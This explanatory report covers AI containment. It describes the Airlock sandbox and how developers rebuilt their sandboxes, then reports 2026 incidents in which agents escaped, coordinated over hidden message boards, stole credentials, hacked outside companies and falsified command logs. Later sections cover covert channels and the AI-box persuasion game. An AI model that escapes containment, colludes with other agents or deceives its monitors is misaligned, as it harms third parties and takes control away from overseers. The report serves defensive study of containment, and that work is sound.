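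The agent's machine can reach the network and files only through two virtual devices, one for each, which the Airlock machine operates. The two machines exchange data through a region of memory that the host cannot read. Abdollahi and colleagues assume that the agent has complete control of its own machine, including the kernel, and that the host is hostile and may be helping the agent. Even then, each file or network request must pass the policy check in the Airlock machine. An agent that found another way onto the network would not have the user's credentials there.

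The log is meant to outlast the Airlock machine. A program on the machine records each new connection and each file that the agent creates, renames or deletes, and summarises ordinary reading and writing. It links the records with digests, which are short fingerprints of the data, so altering an old record leaves a mismatch. It sends copies to an online ledger that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. A new encrypted web connection must wait until its record is in the ledger. An agent that captured the Airlock machine could write false records from then on and might erase the record of the last few seconds of file activity, but it could not rewrite earlier records. The log covers what crosses the boundary, not everything the agent computes. An agent could still falsify its own list of commands, as OpenAI's agents did, but it could not remove its connections from the ledger.

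To measure how much Airlock slows an agent, Abdollahi and colleagues gave one 12 tasks, six times each, with and without it. An average task took 85.7 seconds in an ordinary arrangement with a single protected machine, 91.4 seconds with Airlock, and 95.0 seconds with Airlock and its log switched on, about 11 per cent longer than in the ordinary arrangement. Work on the local computer slowed by 33 per cent, but a user would hardly notice because the agent spent most of its time waiting for the model. Large transfers between the two machines slowed more, to 51 to 70 per cent below the normal rate. Most file operations lost 14 per cent or less of their speed, but small writes that had to reach the disk immediately took two and a half times as long.

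No commercial processor with Arm's protections was available, so the speed measurements come from a cheap circuit board that imitates them in software. Real hardware may well be faster. The board lacks the hardware that is supposed to enforce the barrier, so it cannot show whether the barrier holds. The argument that Airlock is secure is based on an analysis of its design, and nobody has yet reported a test like the one at Trail of Bits.

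Airlock's trusted computing base consists of the processor, its firmware (including Airlock's additions) and everything in the Airlock machine. The base is smaller than in most designs, but it isn't tiny because the Airlock machine includes a Linux kernel. The agent can reach it only through the two devices, a much narrower route than an ordinary container offers. The design also depends on the user to choose the right policies.

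Airlock does not eliminate Lampson's covert channels. The agent's machine must still contact the host occasionally to read its device settings, and if the host is hostile, the timing or content of those contacts could carry a message. So could competition for shared parts of the processor. Abdollahi and colleagues set aside physical attacks, attempts to make the system stop working, and misuse of services that the policy permits. If the policy lets an agent contact a vulnerable package service, Airlock will deliver the agent's requests and log them accurately, so this design would not by itself have prevented OpenAI's escape.

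### The redesigned sandboxes at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI rebuilt its research environment after its agents broke into Hugging Face. High-risk code from models must now run in sandboxes based on virtual machines, behind two separate layers of network control, one in the sandbox and one in the cluster of computers it runs on. Further controls are meant to stop a compromised program from changing its own limits. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the aim is that no single compromise of a workload or supporting service is enough to reach the internet. The company also removed some shared services and restricted or isolated others. It halted one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it did part of this work.

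Anthropic concluded that it had been relying largely on one layer, the configuration of the test environment. It moved its riskiest internal security tests to stronger isolation and drew up rules for itself and for the outside organisations that test its unreleased models without the usual safeguards. By default, security tests must run without internet access. The only connection out of the sandbox goes to the servers that run the model, and the key for that connection stays outside the sandbox.

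The rules also require testers to confirm before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed and that each task can be solved. The first check could have caught the open connection behind Anthropic's own incidents. The second matters because an agent with an impossible task tends to look for other ways to finish it. OpenAI's experience supports this. The 22 per cent of its ExploitGym tasks that no model had ever solved made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

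The most unusual check uses the model that is about to be tested. Testers first ask it to look for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration, then tell it to try to escape, and to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, the sandbox has no internet access, and ideally a second sandbox surrounds it, much as in SandboxEscapeBench. The search for flaws improves as the model does, but it depends on the model trying hard and reporting honestly, while containment is meant to avoid relying on the model's good behaviour. Testers learn something definite if the model reports a way out, but if it reports nothing, the sandbox may be sound, or the model may have missed a flaw or kept quiet about one.

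OpenAI's first round of changes did not stop its agents from escaping again in September, and the company paused training a second time, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. A month later, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described a further redesign around an offline environment. The company set its strongest models to attack the new boundaries, and they escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks that should have been isolated. These findings extend the Trail of Bits result to virtual machines deliberately hardened by a leading developer. OpenAI has kept the approach, and its November 2026 overview, *Managing frontier AI risk*, names sandboxes as its safeguard for models during research.

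### Sandboxes on developers' own computers

Few programmers have arrangements like these. Prasakis surveyed 68 people who use coding agents and found that 26 (38 per cent) were running their agents in a sandbox, seven had stopped using one, and 35 had never used one. Most of those 35 had never considered it, and about a quarter thought the benefit was not worth the effort.

Prasakis calls the survey informal. He recruited people through his own contacts, a Zurich start-up community, and his university, and a third of them worked in security. This group probably uses sandboxes more than programmers in general, so the true share may be lower. But some coding tools have a built-in sandbox, and a few respondents may have been using one without knowing it.

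The current and former users complained most about getting network connections to work and having to set everything up again inside the sandbox, followed closely by sharing files. These problems come from the isolation itself, since a sandbox that shared all of the host's files, logins and connections would be convenient but protect almost nothing. Rashidi reviewed 290 public reports of agent misuse and found that developers often face a similar choice between giving an agent all their files and approving its actions one at a time. SideKernel compromises by automatically opening the current folder to the agent, because programmers expect that, even though the agent may then damage anything in it.

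## What went wrong when containment failed in 2026?

In 2026, AI agents attacked or interfered with outside organisations' computers during tests and training runs at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and AISI. OpenAI's agents had to get past several barriers to break into Hugging Face. Most of the other agents already had internet access, because someone had misconfigured a sandbox or deliberately given them access.

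### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The trouble at OpenAI began three months before the company understood it. According to OpenAI's log of events, on 20 April an agent wrote a file of its own to the internal package service, which was meant only to supply software. On 12 May, an agent that was missing a file of protein data left a note on the service asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and began leaving their own. The layer that failed was the separation between tests, which the agents could get past without breaking anything because their shared login let them write to the service.

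By 26 May the network boundary had failed too. Agents used a flaw in the package service to reach the internet, and at about the same time a team inside OpenAI noticed the message board and the forbidden connections. That day, other agents misused a filtered web connection that OpenAI had allowed them. They found exposed credentials for other people's Hugging Face accounts online and used them to set up a relay on Hugging Face's site that could reach other addresses. OpenAI has found no link between this episode and the July break-in six weeks later.

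On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym took over the package service by exploiting an unknown flaw that turned their ordinary login into an administrator's. On 27 June, OpenAI's security monitoring detected a scan of the internal network and raised an alert. Detection worked at this point, but the human response failed because the on-call staff let the run continue. The agents ran their own commands on the service for another week, until their traffic overloaded it late on 4 July.

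The outage finally led OpenAI to act. On 5 July, responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that somebody had administrator control, so they took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response were unaware of the message board at that time. Yet one team had seen the board in May, and the on-call staff had identified it on 27 June. The people who knew about it evidently did not pass the news on, or did not explain why it mattered.

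Engineers brought a rebuilt service online on 6 July. They stopped giving new runs the shared login, blocked the routes that the agents had exploited and limited the kinds of request agents could make. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, an agent reached the public internet through the rebuilt service. The engineers had fixed the faults they knew about, but the service still connected the agents' network to the outside, and the agents found another fault.

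On 9 July, two agents independently took control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes, so that layer of containment failed as well. OpenAI's outbound network controls stopped one of the agents at first, but it got past them through the package service.

The next day an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents. On Saturday 11 July, agents uploaded malicious datasets that Hugging Face's servers processed automatically, and by the afternoon they could run commands on one of those servers. Hugging Face's handling of untrusted data had failed. The barriers inside its network then failed too, and in under 13 hours the agents went from a single server to administrator-level control over several groups of machines. By 13 July they had run code on 41 servers, downloaded four private code repositories and copied private data,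 including material from a cybersecurity benchmark.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its detection system uses language models to sort through security signals, and a combination of signals revealed the intruders, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company cut off their access on 13 July, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. It found no sign that they had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site. When it published its account on 16 July, it still did not know whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether the intruders had taken any OpenAI data.

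The alert OpenAI received on 19 July concerned a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own infrastructure. Five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first steps to stop the tests. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, including some that belonged to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They also took over a host computer through a publicly known Linux flaw that OpenAI had not yet patched.

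By 20 July, the agents had been back online for 12 days. That day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among their files. Hugging Face recognised two of the credentials and had also found the address of OpenAI's package service in its own investigation. OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident on 21 July.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic began its search on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By 24 July it had found three incidents among 141,006 runs, the earliest from April. A fourth, from January, was found in August. All four happened in test environments that Irregular, an outside testing company, had built for Anthropic. Each agent had to break into a fictional target to retrieve a flag, and was told in its instructions that it had no internet access.

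The network configuration failed, so none of these agents had to defeat a sandbox. Anthropic attributes the error to a misunderstanding with Irregular. The checks behind the configuration also failed; better testing of the connection beforehand, or live monitoring, could have exposed the mistake. Anthropic later reported that each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so even reviewing the network logs daily might have caught some of the attacks in progress.

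Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web domain happened to match the name of the model's fictional target. Across four runs it took login details, got into a database with several hundred rows of live data, and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5's malicious package stayed on the public code library for about an hour, and 15 computers ran it. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to scan them, and the model used credentials from that computer to get into the company's database.

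An internal research model could not reach its assigned target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's web application. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried and failed to abort its task, then broke into third parties' systems. The code library's automatic checks removed the malicious package. But by the time of the July report, Anthropic had managed to reach two of the three organisations it covered, and neither had noticed anything.

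Anthropic missed the January incident at first because its search left out a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found these transcripts while assembling material for METR. A search that covers only the runs believed to have internet access will miss incidents in any run wrongly believed to be offline. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and a Claude model reviewed them. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar or worse severity.

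That wording does not rule out less serious cases, and at least one has since emerged. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), who keeps a list of such incidents, quotes an October report in *The New York Times* that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the US State Department's website.

### Cases at other developers and at AISI

Irregular's test environment also gave an OpenAI model internet access by mistake. OpenAI (2026) reported that the model broke into a website with the same name as its fictional target, then operated the site using credentials it found. This is so similar to the Opus 4.7 case that the two models may have been doing the same exercise.

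Meta confirmed on 5 August that its model Muse Spark had hacked another company. Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* reports that a Meta spokesperson blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites an unnamed source who said the model had changed the company's internal systems.

Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, again during a test that Irregular ran. Willison records that it guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. Google knew about the break-ins in July but confirmed them only in September, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked. It explained that the model had done no harm and had ended each intrusion once it determined that the company was real.

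AISI deliberately gave agents internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions had caused harm.

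The AISI sandbox held, and no agent tried to break out of it. The failure was that AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. The activity began on 25 July, and on 28 July AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network. Within an hour, staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines.

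More OpenAI cases emerged in September and October. Outside researchers found that agents with permitted web access, apparently for research tasks, had exchanged messages on public wikis for weeks, starting in May. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its sites and found unauthorised edits and failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool. Willison also lists a May attack, which OpenAI had not disclosed, on RubyGems, a public library of software packages.

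### Causes and detection

Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) contrasts the configuration errors at Meta and Anthropic with the unknown flaw that OpenAI's agents exploited. The contrast is sound, but it leaves out deliberately granted access and warnings that nobody acted on.

| Cause | Case | Time until somebody noticed | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox defeated | OpenAI agents reach the internet, 26 May | Very little | A team inside OpenAI |
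| Sandbox defeated | OpenAI agents reach the internet on 8 July and enter Hugging Face on 11 July | About 2 days at Hugging Face, 11 days at OpenAI | Hugging Face, then OpenAI's security monitoring |
| Warning not acted on | OpenAI agents take over the package service, 26 June | 1 day to the alert, 9 days to any action | OpenAI's security monitoring |
| Sandbox misconfigured | Anthropic, one incident in January | About 7 months | Anthropic, while gathering transcripts for METR |
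| Sandbox misconfigured | Anthropic, three incidents from April onwards | Up to about 3 months | Anthropic, in a search of old runs |
| Sandbox misconfigured | OpenAI model at Irregular | Unclear | Irregular |
| Sandbox misconfigured | Meta's Muse Spark | Unclear | Unclear |
| Sandbox misconfigured (probably) | Google's Gemini, three companies in May | Up to about 2 months | Unclear |
| Access granted on purpose | AISI, from 25 July | 3 days | AISI's security monitoring |
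| Access granted on purpose | OpenAI agents on public wikis, from May | About 4 months until publication | Outside researchers |

The misconfigured sandboxes took the longest to discover, probably in part because an agent using an open connection breaks no network rule and so triggers no alarm. The agents at OpenAI and AISI were detected because they did things that look suspicious on any network, such as scanning it or sending data through an anonymity service. AISI admits that its alert came from general security monitoring because it had no live monitoring of the test itself.

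Faster detection helped only when someone acted on it. OpenAI had the quickest warnings, in May and June, but they prevented nothing. AISI received its alert three days after the incident began and ended the incident within an hour of the alert.

### The 2016 requirements, and isolation between tests

Developers broke the ban on unintended channels more often than any other of the six requirements that Babcock and colleagues set out in 2016. They broke it at OpenAI and in the Irregular cases. AISI is harder to fault on this point because its channel was intentional. The requirement covers which channels an agent may have, but not what the agent may do with a permitted one. AISI now plans detailed network controls for its cybersecurity tests, and testers will have to justify internet access each time.

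The requirement for reliable checks has a similar gap, because it doesn't cover what happens after an alarm. OpenAI's monitoring met the requirement on 27 June, in the sense that it raised a correct alarm, but the decision to carry on came afterwards.

Poor isolation between tests did the most to increase the damage. METR found that more than 50 agents joined the main message board within a few hours of its first message on 8 July, and that about 700 eventually took part in the attack on Hugging Face. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 60 per cent of the messages and files on the board related to the attack. In Anthropic's incidents, each run involved one agent working alone. Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs, with no sign that any run had information about the others. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differed, but Anthropic's agents could not build on one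 another's discoveries.

Isolation was also hard to restore because OpenAI's agents had more than one way to share information. OpenAI estimates that the main message board carried at least 95 per cent of the unauthorised messages that passed through the package service, but closing it alone would have left the agents with other boards to use. One of these was active about five hours before the main board. Some agents also exchanged files through outside websites. Before any of them had tried to communicate, the agents could already see traces of each other's downloads in the package service.

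AISI ran its agents in virtual machines isolated from its other systems, but the agents still helped one another. One left instructions and accounts on the public internet, and later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol used an access key that another developer's agent had left exposed. A developer cannot isolate tests from one another while all the agents are online, because each agent can read what the others post.

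### Were these ordinary security failures?

Some of the companies described their incidents as familiar lapses. In July, Anthropic called its cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, and Meta described an inadvertent error. Much of the record supports that description. Claude got into companies by exploiting weak passwords and pages that required no login. OpenAI had given many runs the same login and was running Linux with a known flaw. AISI had not reviewed an old decision. Security engineers have dealt with problems like these for decades, and OpenAI writes that groups of attacking agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions".

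OpenAI's case fits this description less well than the Irregular cases do. Its agents found at least four previously unknown flaws in the package service, which no company could have patched beforehand. An offline package service would still have helped, but OpenAI says it had balanced security against usefulness based on the threat as it then understood it, and it had not expected hundreds of agents to pool what they learned. Speed also mattered, and in a later account that Willison quotes, Hugging Face observes that attacks at machine speed make "ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders".

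In every case the attack went outward from the test machine, which is unusual. When an engineer leaves a connection open on a normal test machine, the main worry is that an attacker will get in. Here the developers had put a capable attacker on the machine and told it to break into something, so the same mistake endangered everyone else on the internet.

The amount of harm also depended on the model. According to Google, Gemini stopped when it recognised that a company was real, whereas Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising the same thing. This is not a fair comparison of the two models, because the exercises differed and Google has an interest in a flattering account. But configuration alone does not explain why one stopped and the other continued.

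Anthropic withdrew its July description in September, after concluding from further experiments that its models had been reckless and had explained away strong evidence that they were on the real internet. Claude Mythos Preview had earlier been reckless in a milder way when it used low-level access to running programs to search for users' credentials.

In a letter about the Meta case, the Office of US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and asked for federal standards for testing and containment. The letter also refers to the models' successful efforts to gain internet access. This fairly describes what OpenAI's agents did, but the models in Irregular's environment already had a connection.

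Anthropic now requires a check before each test to confirm that the sandbox is sealed. This check would probably have prevented the Irregular cases, but it would not have stopped OpenAI's agents, because their sandboxes had no direct connection for it to detect.

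## Can an AI more capable than its keepers be contained?

OpenAI's staff could work out afterwards what their agents had done. Many writers on AI safety worry more about superintelligence, which Bostrom defines as an intellect "smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Some argue that containing such a system is mathematically impossible. Others expect it to persuade someone to release it, or to find flaws in its sandbox that no human engineer had noticed.

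### The proof from the halting problem

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) make the mathematical argument in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*. They model a superintelligent machine as a program, R, that takes in the state of the world, D, and acts on the world according to its output, R(D). They call the machine "containable" if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict that R(D) will harm humans, and lets it act otherwise. Switching the machine off for good would prevent all harm, but it would not count as containment under this definition because it would also stop harmless actions.

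A containment strategy that allows only harmless programs to run needs a way to predict harm, so Alfonseca and colleagues imagine a program called Harm(R, D). For any program R and input D, Harm always finishes and correctly reports whether running R on D would harm humans. A second program, Control, would use the report to allow or disable the run.

Their proof that Harm cannot exist relies on the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run for ever. In the 1930s Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no single procedure can answer that question correctly in every case, although many particular cases are easy.

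For any program T and input I, we can write a program, HaltHarm(T, I), that runs T on I and then, if T halts, does something that harms people. Running T is harmless in itself, so HaltHarm causes harm if and only if T halts on I. Applying Harm to HaltHarm would therefore show whether T halts. Since T and I could be anything, Harm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so Harm cannot exist.

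That result concerns programs in general. To extend it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that R is complex enough to simulate any other program, that D can include any input such a program might take, and that R's language contains at least one operation that harms humans. A superintelligence then contains every possible program, including the troublesome ones, and they conclude that the containment problem is "incomputable".

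### What the proof leaves open

In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) mainly objects that engineers have to judge particular programs, not arbitrary ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but mathematicians can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Researchers have likewise proved that a whole operating system meets its specification. CSER adds that developers could design an AI that does not run arbitrary programs inside itself.

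Alfonseca and colleagues write that formal proofs of correctness work only for very restricted programs and inputs, such as those in train scheduling, and that a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change could not be restricted in this way. They may be right, but the second claim is a prediction about useful AI and not part of their theorem.

Alfonseca and colleagues also assume too little about superintelligence. A machine could be able to simulate every program and still never use its harmful operation, in which case the correct answer from Harm would be "no" for every input. The theorem applies to a particular machine only if its harmful actions depend on how arbitrary simulations turn out, and they do not show that a superintelligence's would.

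A more basic difficulty is that a sandbox can work without Harm. If it has no network connection, it blocks all traffic, so nobody has to predict which traffic is harmful. The proof itself depends on this kind of isolation. HaltHarm works as intended only because T cannot hurt anybody while it runs, since a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, "is isolated from the external world". A proof that assumes isolation can hardly show that isolation is impossible. It doesn't show that real isolation is possible either, because real computers leak information in ways that the model leaves out.

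The journal version, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), is more careful. Its abstract calls "total containment" impossible, where the preprint's said "such containment". The argument now starts from a perfectly contained machine and considers whether people could verify that it is harmless. Read this way, the theorem is about whether to let the machine out, and has little bearing on whether anyone can contain it. The paper also concedes that approximate checks are possible, with an error rate that can be as small as one likes but never zero. The Max Planck Society publicized the work under a less careful title, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*.

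A checker can also avoid dangerous errors by being cautious. One reader's reply to the essay *Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible* describes an analyser that passes some programs as secure, rejects others for a stated reason, and sends the rest back for improvement. Such an analyser is possible despite the halting problem, but if it always finishes and never passes a harmful program, it must refuse infinitely many harmless ones. If it wrongly refused only finitely many, a programmer could list them as exceptions and obtain the perfect checker that the halting problem rules out.

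*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical program that contains a copy of the checker, runs it on its own code, and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker passes the program, the program misbehaves. If a cautious checker refuses it, the program would have behaved well, so the refusal was unnecessary but did no damage.

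Melo and colleagues take the impossibility result as a reason to design AI systems differently. Developers could build a system from parts already proved safe, using only combinations that preserve the proof. Or they could check each output and replace any that a judging program rejects with a harmless default. This filter works on any model that is certain to halt, such as an ordinary neural network producing a single output. The problem returns with agents, because an agent runs the model in a loop that might never end, and because the filter judges each output separately and not their combined effect. Developers can limit the number of steps, but they still have to write the judging program, which Melo and colleagues consider the main practical difficulty.

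The halting problem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have finite memory. Melo and colleagues point out that this helps little, because checking one computer exhaustively would take a far larger one.

*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) questions the definition of containment. Fox accepts that no general procedure can decide whether a machine is contained if containment depends only on the outputs it gives for each input. But two machines can give identical outputs while one briefly writes a secret into its memory, where an observer could read it. If containment also depends on how a machine works, as Fox thinks it should, the standard undecidability theorem no longer applies. Fox still suspects that containment is undecidable, partly because an AI might talk a person into releasing it, but human susceptibility to persuasion has no obvious bearing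 on what a program can compute.

The theorem does rule out a release test that correctly determines, for every possible AI, whether it will do harm, even if another AI performs the test. Yampolskiy (2020) argues in *On Controllability of AI* that anything less is inadequate where human extinction is at stake, because "there is no such thing as partial safety". Haider defines complete control as full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements, and also concludes that it is unattainable. Hardly any technology meets that standard, and Alfonseca and colleagues themselves observe that people run billions of programs without a formal guarantee.

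They doubt that the same confidence would be justified with a superintelligence, and there is good reason for doubt even without their theorem. A small error rate is reassuring when errors fall at random, but a machine that understood its checker could search for the cases the checker gets wrong.

### Could it talk its way out?

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, was arguing with people who thought they could simply refuse to release a dangerous AI. He offered to play the AI in a private text chat lasting at least two hours, against a sceptic who played the gatekeeper and had sole power to let it out. Yudkowsky would pay $10 if the gatekeeper didn't let it out. Nathan Russell played in March and David McFadzean played in July, for $20, and both let the AI out.

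Yudkowsky wrote down the rules after the second game. The person playing the AI may argue in any way, honest or not, but may not offer or threaten anything in the real world. The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly and willingly, so a release obtained by trickery does not count. The gatekeeper must keep talking until time is up, but may be illogical, drop out of character or keep refusing. Some rules favour the AI. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI's player can announce one, and both must treat it as real. The gatekeeper also may not consult friends.

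Neither player may reveal what happened, apart from the result. In a July 2002 message, Yudkowsky explained that he did not want people to read the transcript and decide that they would not have been convinced.

He later played three more games, after people began offering him thousands of dollars. He reports in *Shut up and do the impossible!* that he won the first and lost the other two, for a total of three wins in five games. The new opponents seemed curious but not sincerely convinced they could resist. He then stopped because he disliked what losing did to him.

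Other people have repeated the game with mixed results. Fox cites a larger series by Corwin in 2002 with similar outcomes. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, a player called Tuxedage reports winning once as the gatekeeper and once as the AI. The losing gatekeeper, SoundLogic, later decided that releasing the AI had been a mistake, though with a real AI it might have been too late by then. Tuxedage then lost two games as the AI, one of which lasted two and a half hours and produced about 13,000 words. Despite winning once as the AI, Tuxedage thinks that gatekeepers should win by default and calls the exceptions a statistical anomaly.

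In these games, a few people who expected to refuse to release the AI gave in, even though the AI was played by a human. This refutes the claim that anybody can always just say no. The results can't be used to estimate how often guards give in, because the players were self-selected and nobody knows how many other games took place. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Without transcripts, outsiders also can't tell whether the winning argument would work on a trained guard, or whether it worked only because nothing real was at stake. They usually have to trust the players that nobody broke the rules, although a third party read the log of Tuxedage's win and confirmed that it followed them.

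Publishing the details does not settle the argument either. *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (pinkgothic, 2015) describes a win for the AI. One commenter responded that he would never have done what that gatekeeper did, a reaction much like the one Yudkowsky had predicted. He still found the account convincing evidence of what would happen with a real AI.

Experiments with actual models are more informative, though the stakes are lower. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports that leading models were more persuasive than people paid to persuade, but that participants complied less over repeated interactions, once they had seen the AI was unreliable. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) found that, among 120 people, a model achieved its hidden goal in 65.4 per cent of decisions, and in 30.4 per cent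 when a weaker model privately advised them. Unlike a gatekeeper, none of the participants had resolved beforehand to refuse.

The incidents of 2026 do not suggest that persuasion is currently the easiest way for an AI to escape containment. When an agent in AISI's tests invented people to vouch for its malicious code, the human maintainer still rejected the code. At OpenAI, staff let a run continue after a correct alarm without any agent persuading them to.

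An organisation can also avoid depending on one gatekeeper by requiring several people to approve a release, or by giving the people who talk to the AI no power to release it. Yudkowsky suggested testing versions of his AI-box experiment with a committee, or with a gatekeeper who could physically free the AI but has no right to. Such rules would stop an AI that has to win over a single person in two hours, but would do less against one that gives good advice for months until everybody wants it to have more access.

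### Narrowing the channel

If conversation with an AI is dangerous, its keepers can restrict it. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom examined an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. Alfonseca and colleagues note that open-ended answers still leave room for manipulation. They also report that Yampolskiy proposed in 2012 limiting the AI to yes-or-no answers. According to Babcock and colleagues, Yampolskiy also ranked kinds of communication by how much information they carry and introduced the idea of "safe questions".

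An AI that gives n yes-or-no answers can send at most 2ⁿ different messages. Ten answers allow only 1,024 messages, far too few for a persuasive speech. A page of 2,000 characters, at eight binary digits each, takes 16,000 yes-or-no answers. This limit holds only if the AI can communicate solely through its answers. If it can also choose how long to wait before answering, the delays can carry a message too.

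Limiting an AI to a few yes-or-no answers also makes it less useful. Twenty answers are enough to pick out one of about a million drug candidates, but only if people have already listed them. To get a design that nobody has thought of, the keepers would have to ask thousands of questions, and the answers would let out as much information as the limit was meant to block. An AI that writes software or runs experiments could not work this way at all. Fox, following the philosopher David Chalmers, argues that a machine sealed off from all information about the real world cannot help with any real problem.

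A short answer can also do harm if it is false and people act on it. For example, an AI could wrongly answer "yes" when asked whether a reactor design is safe. The restriction is therefore most useful when people can check the answer, or when acting on either answer would be safe.

Keepers can recover some of the usefulness by having a program read the long answers. For example, the AI could write a mathematical proof that no person sees, while a simple proof checker reports only whether the proof is valid. People would learn something new, and the AI would have almost no chance to influence them. The checker would be part of the trusted computing base, because the AI could try to exploit a flaw in it.

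None of these measures limits what the AI does to the computer it runs on. In 2017, Babcock and colleagues thought that work on the human side of containment had made encouraging progress, but that essentially nobody had worked on stopping an AI from hacking its way out.

### Who finds the flaws first?

Babcock and colleagues looked up the main virtualization and sandboxing products in a public database of security flaws. Every product they checked had had critical flaws discovered in the previous two years, and the continuing rate of discovery suggested there were many more. They thought people could probably find and fix all the flaws that were easy enough for a human to find, but they saw no reason to think that any of the products would withstand a greater-than-human intelligence, either then or in the future.

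According to a saying in computer security, anyone can invent a security system "that he himself cannot break". If the AI is better at finding flaws than the engineers who built its sandbox, their failure to find a way out is weak evidence that the AI won't find one.

That argument is weaker if the developers have AI too. OpenAI and Anthropic already use their models to attack their own sandboxes, which lets them fix the flaws the models find. Developers can also search the source code for weeks, with many copies of a model and no alarms to avoid. A contained agent has to work from inside, in limited time, and a failed attempt may crash the sandbox, as in AISI's benchmark.

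An agent needs only one way out, while its developers have to close them all. Suppose a boundary has n flaws, each enough for an escape, and the developers' search finds each one independently with probability p. By Lusser's rule for missile parts, they find all of them with probability pⁿ. A search that finds each flaw 99 per cent of the time would find all ten flaws in a boundary about 90 per cent of the time, but would usually miss at least one if there were a hundred. So reducing the amount of exposed software can help as much as a better search. Real flaws are not found independently, and one that the developers' model misses is likely to be of a kind that similar models also miss, though a stronger model inside the sandbox might find it. But some escapes need several flaws in a row, like the chain of four in the Trail of Bits test, and fixing any one of them prevents the escape.

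Using each model to strengthen the sandbox for its successor works only if models improve gradually. Babcock and colleagues also consider a "hard takeoff", in which an AI improves its own design and each improvement helps it find more. The model inside could then be far better at finding flaws than any model that had checked the sandbox. Having the new model check its own sandbox would help only if it searched honestly.

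Finding flaws also helps only if somebody fixes them in time. OpenAI lost a host computer to a Linux flaw that was already public. AI tools may find flaws faster than software companies can test and distribute repairs, and each repair can introduce new flaws. Developers therefore have the advantage when the boundary is small and rarely changes, when repairs are in place before a run begins, and when the model searching for flaws is about as capable as the one inside. The AI gains the advantage when developers keep adding services and exceptions, or when a new model is much stronger than the last.

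Developers can get some idea of which side is ahead by counting what each new search finds. If long searches by their best models stop turning up new ways out, the boundary may be close to sound, provided the models are really trying. Apart from the brief Firecracker test, the searches reported in 2026 by Trail of Bits and by OpenAI's own models were still finding new ways out.

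## How is a failure mode and effects analysis carried out on an AI system?

Besides software flaws, an FMEA of a containment system can cover badly written tasks, monitors that miss attacks and staff who misjudge alerts.

### The procedure

Suppose a developer plans to test how well an agent can break into software. The agent will work in a sandbox and fetch packages from a shared internal service. One person rarely knows such a system well enough to analyse it alone. Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, recommends a team drawn from several departments. Here, the team might consist of the engineer who maintains the sandbox, an author of the test tasks, someone who works on monitoring and a researcher who knows the model.

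The team begins by drawing the system's boundary. In a diagram of a machine, blocks stand for components, and arrows show where they touch or oil flows between them. For an agent, the arrows would show data, commands and credentials. The boundary limits what the team can find. If the diagram stops at the edge of the sandbox, nobody will ask what the package service can reach.

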